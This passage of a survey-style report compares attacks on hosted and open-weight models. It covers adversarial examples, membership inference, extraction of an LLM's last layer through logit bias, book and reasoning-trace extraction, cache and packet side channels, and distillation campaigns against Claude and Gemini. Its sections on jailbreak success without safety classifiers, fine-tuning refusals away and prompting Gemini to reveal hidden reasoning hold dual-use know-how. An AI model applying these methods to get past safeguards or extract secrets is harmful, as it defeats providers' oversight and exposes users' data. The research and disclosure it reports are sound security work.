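| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the attackers could see only labels, they made a substitute for the confidence value by adding random noise to many copies of an image and measuring how often the model still gave the wrong label. Without the probabilities, the attacks needed more than 200 times as many queries, but most still succeeded.

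### Following the border with labels alone

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. At each step it makes a random sideways move and then a small move towards the original image, and it keeps the result only if the model is still wrong. The image moves along the border between classes until it looks almost the same as the original.

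They ran this attack and several white-box attacks on the same models. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, another image classifier. The change is the median squared difference per pixel value, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Attack | Access | Change | Predictions | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Weights | 10 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | Weights | 2.2 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
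| DeepFool | Weights | 0.75 | 7 | 37 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 1.0 | 1.2 million | 0 |

The Boundary Attack changed the images less than two of the three white-box attacks did, and only slightly more than DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest border. But DeepFool needed 44 passes through the network, and the Boundary Attack needed about 27,000 times as many. The difference in image change was larger when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. On a third classifier, VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's images had a squared change about 1.7 times that of Carlini and Wagner's.

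An attacker can stop earlier if it only needs a change that people will not notice. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also reduced the number of queries significantly by better estimating directions along the border. But the weights are a large advantage when the query budget is small. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), five white-box steps always produced smaller changes than 1,000 steps of the Boundary Attack.

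Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's hosted models, which recognise brands and celebrities. The attack succeeded on some images with changes as small as those in the laboratory, but for most images the squared change was at least 10,000 times larger. Some of the altered images showed slight visible noise.

### The cost and visibility of an attack

At Clarifai's price, a Boundary Attack of 1.2 million queries would cost $2,880 for a single image. That is too expensive for many uses, such as getting thousands of different spam images past a filter, but someone who needs only one image to work might pay it. The provider might also notice the attack, because both the Boundary Attack and gradient estimation send long series of nearly identical images, the kind of traffic that tools such as PRADA are designed to detect. A white-box attacker sends the provider nothing until the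 image is ready.

Attackers can still split their queries among several accounts, or try transferring attacks from other models first and start querying only if that fails. Secrecy therefore protects a model most when it is too different from public ones for attacks to transfer, and when the provider watches its traffic closely.

### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that can be enough to harm someone. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they trained on than on new ones.

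The attacker needs to know what "more confident" looks like for a particular model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models:

1. The attacker trains several models that imitate the target, using data of its own, so it knows which records each shadow model trained on.
2. It collects the shadow models' confidence values for records they trained on and for records they did not.
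3. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target's answers.

The membership inference attack was tested on models trained with Google's and Amazon's cloud services. The attacker did not need real data for the shadow models, because it could generate artificial records by querying the target. A simpler version skips the classifier and guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the target's confidence is above a threshold. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that this version is almost as accurate.

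### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the weights add nothing to a well-designed membership attack. They assumed that training is partly random and produces a given set of weights with a probability proportional to

e^(−L/T),

where L is the total loss on the training data and T measures how random the training is. Adding one record to the training data changes L only by that record's own loss, ℓ. When the attacker compares the two possibilities, that the record was in the data or was not, everything else about the weights cancels out. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of membership is

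1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − ℓ)/T)),

where τ is the record's typical loss under models that never saw it. The attacker can estimate τ with shadow models. It can calculate ℓ from the API's answer, since ℓ = −ln p. Suppose that T = 1, the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and models that never saw the record give it 0.3 on average. The odds of membership are then 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one, which is a probability of 75%.

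### The evidence that weights help

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, had already found that having the weights helps an attacker. Training adjusts the weights until the gradient of the loss is close to zero for the training records. A white-box attacker can compute this gradient for a record and check whether it is unusually small. The table shows how often the attacks guessed membership correctly; random guessing would score 50%.

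| Target | Through the API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photographs | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, photographs | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, photographs | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Network trained on Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Network trained on shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Almost all of the advantage came from the gradients, since looking at the outputs of the hidden layers improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The attacker was also unusually well informed, because it already knew half of each target's training records.

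The figures describe particular attacks and may understate what is possible with either kind of access. For example, AlexNet correctly labeled 99% of its training images and 44% of new ones. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever AlexNet's label was correct would be right 77.5% of the time. This beats both figures in the first row and requires only labels.

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) explained how the weights could help despite the proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues. The formula e^(−L/T) suits training that adds carefully designed noise and takes ever smaller steps. Ordinary training takes larger steps and stops after a limited number of them, so Suri and colleagues derived a different formula for the best attack in that case. It also includes gradients and the curvature of the loss, and an attacker needs the weights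 to compute the gradients and curvature.

They turned the formula into an attack called IHA and compared it with other attacks on small models. The table shows the percentage of training records each attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. Random guessing would identify 1% of them.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Shopping records | Odd and even digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
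| Loss threshold | API | 0.97% | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| LiRA | API and 127 models like the target | 4.70% | 2.77% | 2.98% |
| SIF | Weights | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0.98% |
| IHA | Weights and all the other training records | 13.69% | 2.61% | 4.06% |

IHA, which uses the weights, found almost three times as many members as LiRA in the shopping data but slightly fewer in the digit data. SIF also uses the weights, but it did no better than guessing. LiRA improved on the loss threshold without using the weights, by comparing the target with similar models.

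On a smaller set of shopping records, IHA still beat a black-box attack that also knew all the other training records, so this knowledge does not fully explain IHA's success. But Suri and colleagues report that IHA is much weaker without that knowledge, so they recommend it for auditors, who can often see the training data, and do not present it as a better tool for criminals.

Recent papers still disagree about how much access to the weights helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites Sablayrolles and colleagues in describing black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, while *LeakBoost* (2026) says white-box attacks typically get stronger signals. The experiments show that weights can help, but the clearest gains went to attackers who already knew much of the training data. Hiding the weights may make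 little difference against an attacker who lacks that knowledge.

Differential privacy limits attackers both with and without the weights. It adds randomness to training so that no single record can affect the weights much. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that with a privacy parameter of 0.01, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 50.25% sure, even with the weights. The added randomness usually makes the model less accurate.

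### Hiding the confidence values

Returning only labels does not prevent membership inference either. Records from the training data tend to lie further from the border between classes, so it takes more noise to change their labels. The attacker adds random noise to a record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), label-only attacks performed about as well as earlier attacks that used confidence values. On data other than images, they came within four percentage points of those earlier attacks using 10,000 queries.

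That is a lot of queries if the attacker wants to check many people. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks usually identify few members when false accusations must be kept rare, so hiding confidence values may still protect people from an attacker who needs to be nearly certain.

### Language models that return only text

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial language-model APIs do not return the probabilities that older membership attacks need. Researchers have therefore developed attacks that use only text.

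*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that looks for short word sequences shared by the model's output and the text being tested. It matched or beat leading white-box attacks on several benchmarks, but worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned texts into multiple-choice questions and used the model's answers to infer whether each text was in the training data. On average over six models, including GPT-4o, their attack had an 87.3% chance of scoring a text from the training data higher than one from outside it.

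Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, used a model's text to estimate the probabilities that the API hides. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, they identified an average of 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of others. The attack is far better than chance, but its result would be poor evidence about any one text. If 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data, it would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag 495, so about 8% of the flagged texts would be training texts.

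White-box attackers can look for further signs of membership. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a method, memTrace, that examines a language model's hidden states and attention patterns. The survey treats membership inference as closely related to getting a model to repeat its training text, which researchers have also done with commercial chatbots.

### Reconstructing a face

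In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed recognisable faces from face-recognition models, using only a person's name and access to the model. The attacker starts with a blank or average image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows that person. The result reflects what the model has learned about the face and may not match any single photograph.

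As with adversarial examples, the weights matter here because they give the attacker the gradient directly. Tramèr and colleagues got a usable gradient by first copying the face-recognition model. A successful extraction attack can therefore undo much of the protection that isolation gives against other attacks.

### What only the weights allow

Besides testing attacks offline without limits or logs, someone with a language model's weights can leave out safeguards that the provider runs alongside it.

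Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an idea of how much protection such safeguards add. The company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with chemical or biological weapons, and runs separate classifiers that check the conversation. In its tests, attempts to get around the model's refusals succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with the first version. A thief who ran the model without the classifiers would face only the built-in refusals. Anthropic chose the attacks it tested, so success rates could differ with others.

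Anthropic then tested a newer version for more than 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. This result counts vulnerabilities, so it is not comparable with the 4.4% success rate. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. It relies partly on the model's internal computations, which the provider can check because the model runs on its servers. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfect defences.

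Anyone who has a model's weights can also weaken its built-in refusals, which come from training, by training it further on examples in which it answers instead of refusing. Ordinary queries to a hosted model cannot do this because they leave its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning APIs, which adjust a hosted model to a client's own examples, give clients some of this power, but the provider can still inspect the examples and withdraw the resulting model.

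As OpenAI argued when it kept GPT-3 behind an API, an owner cannot take back weights that other people already have. If the owner finds a flaw in the weights, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to that version or delete the old one.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the closest comparisons. For refusals, the figure under "with the weights" is Anthropic's result without classifiers, because someone with the weights could run the model without them.

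| Attack | Tested by | With the weights | Without the weights | What isolation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a photograph to change its label | Brendel and colleagues | Squared change of 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ after 44 passes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ after 1.2 million queries | Raised the cost enormously, with little effect on quality |
| Fooling a digit model trained against changes of 0.15, using changes of 0.3 | Papernot and colleagues | 10.12% success | 38.54% success | Nothing, since someone with the weights could also use a substitute |
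| Fooling a digit model trained against changes of 0.3, using changes of 0.4 | Papernot and colleagues | 29.56% success | 10.30% success | Cut success by about two-thirds |
| Membership inference on DenseNet | Nasr and colleagues | 74.3% correct | 67.7% correct | Cut accuracy by 6.6 percentage points |
| Membership inference on shopping records | Suri and colleagues | 13.69% of members found | 4.70% found | Cut detection by about two-thirds, compared with an attacker who knew all the other records |
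| Reconstructing 40 faces | Tramèr and colleagues | No queries once the attacker has a copy, which took 41,216 | About 800,000 queries, by estimate | Raised the cost until the attacker copied the model |
| Talking a language model out of its refusals | Anthropic | 86% success | 4.4% success | Let the provider add safeguards that clients cannot remove |
| Training the refusals away | – | Possible | Impossible through ordinary queries | Prevented it, unless the provider offers fine-tuning |

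## Outside researchers' tests of live services

In many of the live tests described so far, researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Since 2023, outsiders have also extracted secrets, including one layer of weights, long passages of training text and hidden reasoning, from models belonging to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Some tests have also exposed what other customers were asking. The companies often changed their services afterwards, so the results often describe weaknesses that may since have been fixed.

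### How the answers reveal a model's width

A language model produces each token in two stages. First, many layers turn the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · (hidden vector).

The hidden size h is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. Meta's original LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to attack models that OpenAI was then selling.

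Suppose a model knows only five words and has h = 2. Its last layer holds two weights for each word: (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "sat", (2, −1) for "ran" and (−1, 3) for "the". Three prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | sat | ran | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 10 |

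The attacker can't see the hidden vectors, but can notice that every logit for prompt C is twice the one for A minus the one for B. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of those for A and B, because every hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. So although each logit vector has five entries, they all lie in the same two-dimensional plane. In general, if the hidden vectors have h entries, the logit vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace.

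To measure h, the attacker stacks the logit vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which describe how far the vectors spread in each of several perpendicular directions. The three rows above have singular values of about 13.0, 7.8 and 0. More prompts would add rows but never a third non-zero value. Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the remaining values are tiny instead of zero, and the attacker looks for the sharp drop. The number of values before the drop is h if the attacker has sent more than h prompts and the hidden vectors and W use all h dimensions.

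Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models whose sizes they knew. For five of them, the result was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same outputs reveal most of the last layer, W. In the example, rows A and B written as columns make a five-by-two matrix that equals W · G, where G contains the two unknown hidden vectors. The attacker therefore knows the layer except for G, a small h-by-h matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker can't fully resolve this uncertainty from a standard transformer's outputs, because different earlier layers could produce the same outputs.

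### Recovering logits that the API did not return

None of the commercial APIs returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that the client could add to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. A client could recover the logits by combining these two features.

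If a client adds a large bias B to an unlikely token i, the token enters the top five and the API returns its log probability. Let R be the token that was likeliest to begin with. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels when the client subtracts one log probability from the other:

zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B.

Each query revealed four logits relative to a fifth. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one complete logit vector took about 25,000 queries. An attacker who wanted only the hidden size, h, needed logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

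Even if the log probabilities had been hidden, clients who could set a bias could still have recovered the logits. They could adjust the bias until a different token ranked first, then calculate the logits from the size of the adjustment. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available.

OpenAI gave permission for attacks on five of its models. The table shows what they cost.

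| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruction version | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chat version | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for the two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in total, and later deleted the weights. The widely quoted estimate of under $2,000 for extracting the layer from GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the instruction version. Extracting it from the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

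### What stayed secret, and what the companies changed

The attack recovered only the last layer. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the last layer contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-weight version it contains only 0.4%. The method relies on the last step being linear, and the earlier layers are not. The exact attacks on small networks can recover such layers, but they do not work on models that take text. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although it reveals the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size.

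According to a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known the method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. After the usual 90 days, Google limited queries that combine log probabilities with a logit bias, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

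The restrictions made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. According to the paper, having both features made the attack about ten times cheaper, so under the restrictions, extracting the last layers of Ada and Babbage would still have cost only about $160 in total. Removing the bias option altogether would have stopped the attack, but some clients use it to control what a model writes. An owner could also disguise a model's width by adding random noise in extra dimensions. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

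### The same structure as a signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the weakness and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024, shortly before OpenAI's restrictions, and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty outputs would have inflated the count. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it.

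Finlayson and colleagues did not want companies to restrict their APIs to protect their models' secrets, because that would also make it harder for clients to notice unannounced updates. Each model's outputs lie in a different subspace, which clients can use as a signature. If the logits change but the subspace does not, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the last layer has changed.

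Clients can identify some models from text alone. LLMmap, a tool described in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. The few logits that some APIs still return carry more information than the answer does. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers used the top 20 logits to predict, more accurately than chance, details they had not asked about in the query.

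Hidden reasoning has leaked as well. In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google services, as described in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Their method stopped working after they told the companies about it. They didn't have the original traces for comparison, but most of the recovered ones had about as many tokens as the APIs reported.

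### Training text from commercial chatbots

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them word for word. Recovering that text is stronger evidence than membership inference provides. In 2023, Nasr and a different group of colleagues made ChatGPT output training text at about 150 times its normal rate, according to Zhou and colleagues. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

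Later work recovered whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that an open Llama model had heavily memorised, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They supplied only the opening lines of each book and counted only nearly exact passages of 100 words or more. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

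| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The costs exclude the initial attempts to get past refusals, which the researchers had to make for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini or Grok. The table should not be read as a ranking, because the settings differed between models and GPT-4.1's refusal to continue after the first chapter does not show that it had memorised less of the book.

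Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered none of it from any of them. The other matches are therefore very unlikely to be coincidence.

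Having the weights makes this kind of extraction more reliable. With the open Llama model, researchers could control how the model chose each word, and they reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel with a method that gives the same result every time. Commercial APIs don't offer that control, and some filter their output for copyrighted text. These limits made extraction less predictable in the tests, but researchers still extracted most of the novel from three of the four models.

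The danger to the model's owner is mainly legal. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American copyright cases about training remarked on the plaintiffs' failure to show that the models could output substantial copies of their books. Anyone with an API account can now look for that evidence.

The companies cannot solve the problem by switching off a setting, because the text is stored in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues notified all four on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chatbot. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some systems.

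### Shared caches and response times

A hosted model answers many clients on the same machines, and this can reveal information about one client's prompts to another. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. With prompt caching, the server stores these results and can reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same words, so it begins its answer sooner. If all clients share one cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

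In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker sent one that matched its first 95%. They repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. To avoid false accusations, they reported caching only if such a difference would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

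The researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. OpenAI did so on an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as the documentation said.

Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about someone's prompt but could not read an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt word by word, an attacker has to detect one extra matching token at a time, and their measurements were not precise enough to do that. Each guess also enters the cache, so a later fast reply may only reflect the attacker's own earlier guess. The risk is greater when the attacker already knows most of the prompt, as with a standard form that has a space for a patient's name.

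The timing also revealed the likely architecture of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not disclosed. The model reused results when two prompts began alike and ended differently. Only some architectures can do this, so the model was almost certainly a decoder-only transformer, the type used in chatbots.

After Gu and colleagues contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache prevents the leak, though its cost to the provider is unclear. Gu and colleagues expected the cost to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. But *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites research in which up to 30% of requests reused the beginning of another user's prompt. It proposes sharing only some cache entries.

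*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) notes that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation. It examines OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many providers. But if a gateway uses the same credentials for all its customers, a provider may treat them as one organisation and let them share a cache.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can often learn the lengths of the tokens in a chatbot's answer without an account with the service. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the content of a packet but not its size, which is the size of the original data plus a constant. If an answer begins "Take two tablets" and each word is one token, someone watching the network can work out that the tokens have 4, 4 and 8 characters, counting the spaces.

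Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. A sentence with just two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 possible completions. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed these down by training a language model to turn sequences of lengths into text. The model used the previous sentence as context and had learned the assistant's typical phrases from sample answers. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. Of the 16 services they examined, 11 were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude.

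Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each packet. Google's chatbot, which groups tokens, was not vulnerable to this attack, but grouping does not hide everything. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of packets to recognise a topic without reconstructing any text. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

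McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the classifier would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, it could find a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm, but that result depends on a small test. When the classifier had to find half the conversations, only 10.5% of its alarms were correct for four of the 17 models, about what a single false alarm among 2,300 unrelated questions would cause. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections cautiously, and they tested only one topic, but they expect an attacker with more data to do better.

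The table shows how three fixes affected the classifier on GPT-4o mini, where they worked relatively poorly. A perfect classifier would score 100%.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, but it makes the answer appear in bursts. Fake packets keep the stream smooth but double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. The researchers think padding probably makes the current attack impractical, even though the attack's score is still high.

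These leaks harm clients and not the model's owner, and they exist because the model is remote.

### Permission, luck and short shelf lives

Researchers can usually attack a company's model only if the company consents or its terms allow the test. Carlini and colleagues attacked only models they had permission to test, and they needed OpenAI to check their answers. Without that help, Finlayson and colleagues had to guess whether the model's hidden dimension was 4,096 or 4,600. Companies that refuse permission may have the same weaknesses, or worse ones, that no one has published.

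Luck matters too, because an attack often depends on one optional feature. The linear algebra was just as valid in 2020 as in 2023, but the researchers could use it only once they noticed that companies offered a logit bias. Results also differ within a single company. OpenAI's embedding model shared its cache across unrelated users while its chat model did not, so testing only one would have given the wrong impression of the other.

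Published tests are also a biased sample, because failed attacks are harder to publish. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had tried each of 22 kinds of attack, out of 25, on at least one commercial service. That count doesn't show how often an attack succeeds on a service picked at random.

According to the same review, researchers had tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as attacks. One likely reason is that only the provider can install most defences. Of the 50 in the review, 30 required its cooperation. When an old attack stops working, outsiders often can't tell whether the provider has removed the weakness or only blocked that version of the attack.

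## Companies' own reports of copying campaigns

A client that copies a model looks much like any other paying customer, so the owner may never notice. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asking which attacks they worried about and which they had encountered. Such surveys can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. In February 2026, three of the largest model owners, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described copying they had found in their own traffic.

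### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

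Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open accounts under false pretences and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it. A per-client detector like PRADA would be of little use against this.

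A single query rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write this, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

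Some of this traffic went beyond collecting answers to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good answers. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure involved and, in some cases, information from other companies. It reports tracing the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matching it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Honest customers switch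 to new models too, so the redirected traffic is weaker evidence than the links to named staff. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust.

### Google's and OpenAI's accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attacker told the model to think in the same language as the question, apparently to make it print the full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

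Google found private companies and researchers around the world trying to extract its models, but in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China on the same day. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and wrote that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. It also thought their methods had matured, from collecting reasoning traces to generating data, cleaning it and training a model to prefer the better answers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had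 used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and distillation had continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration of Anthropic's report. Two companies with separate logs described similar behaviour by the same firm, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, so their conclusions may not be fully independent. The House committee had already found in 2025 that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, according to Mahmood (2026), who testified before the committee in April.

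### The campaigns grow

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers. The table shows all the campaigns for which Anthropic has published a count.

| Developer | Report | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
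| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The September campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. Better detection may explain some of the growth. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

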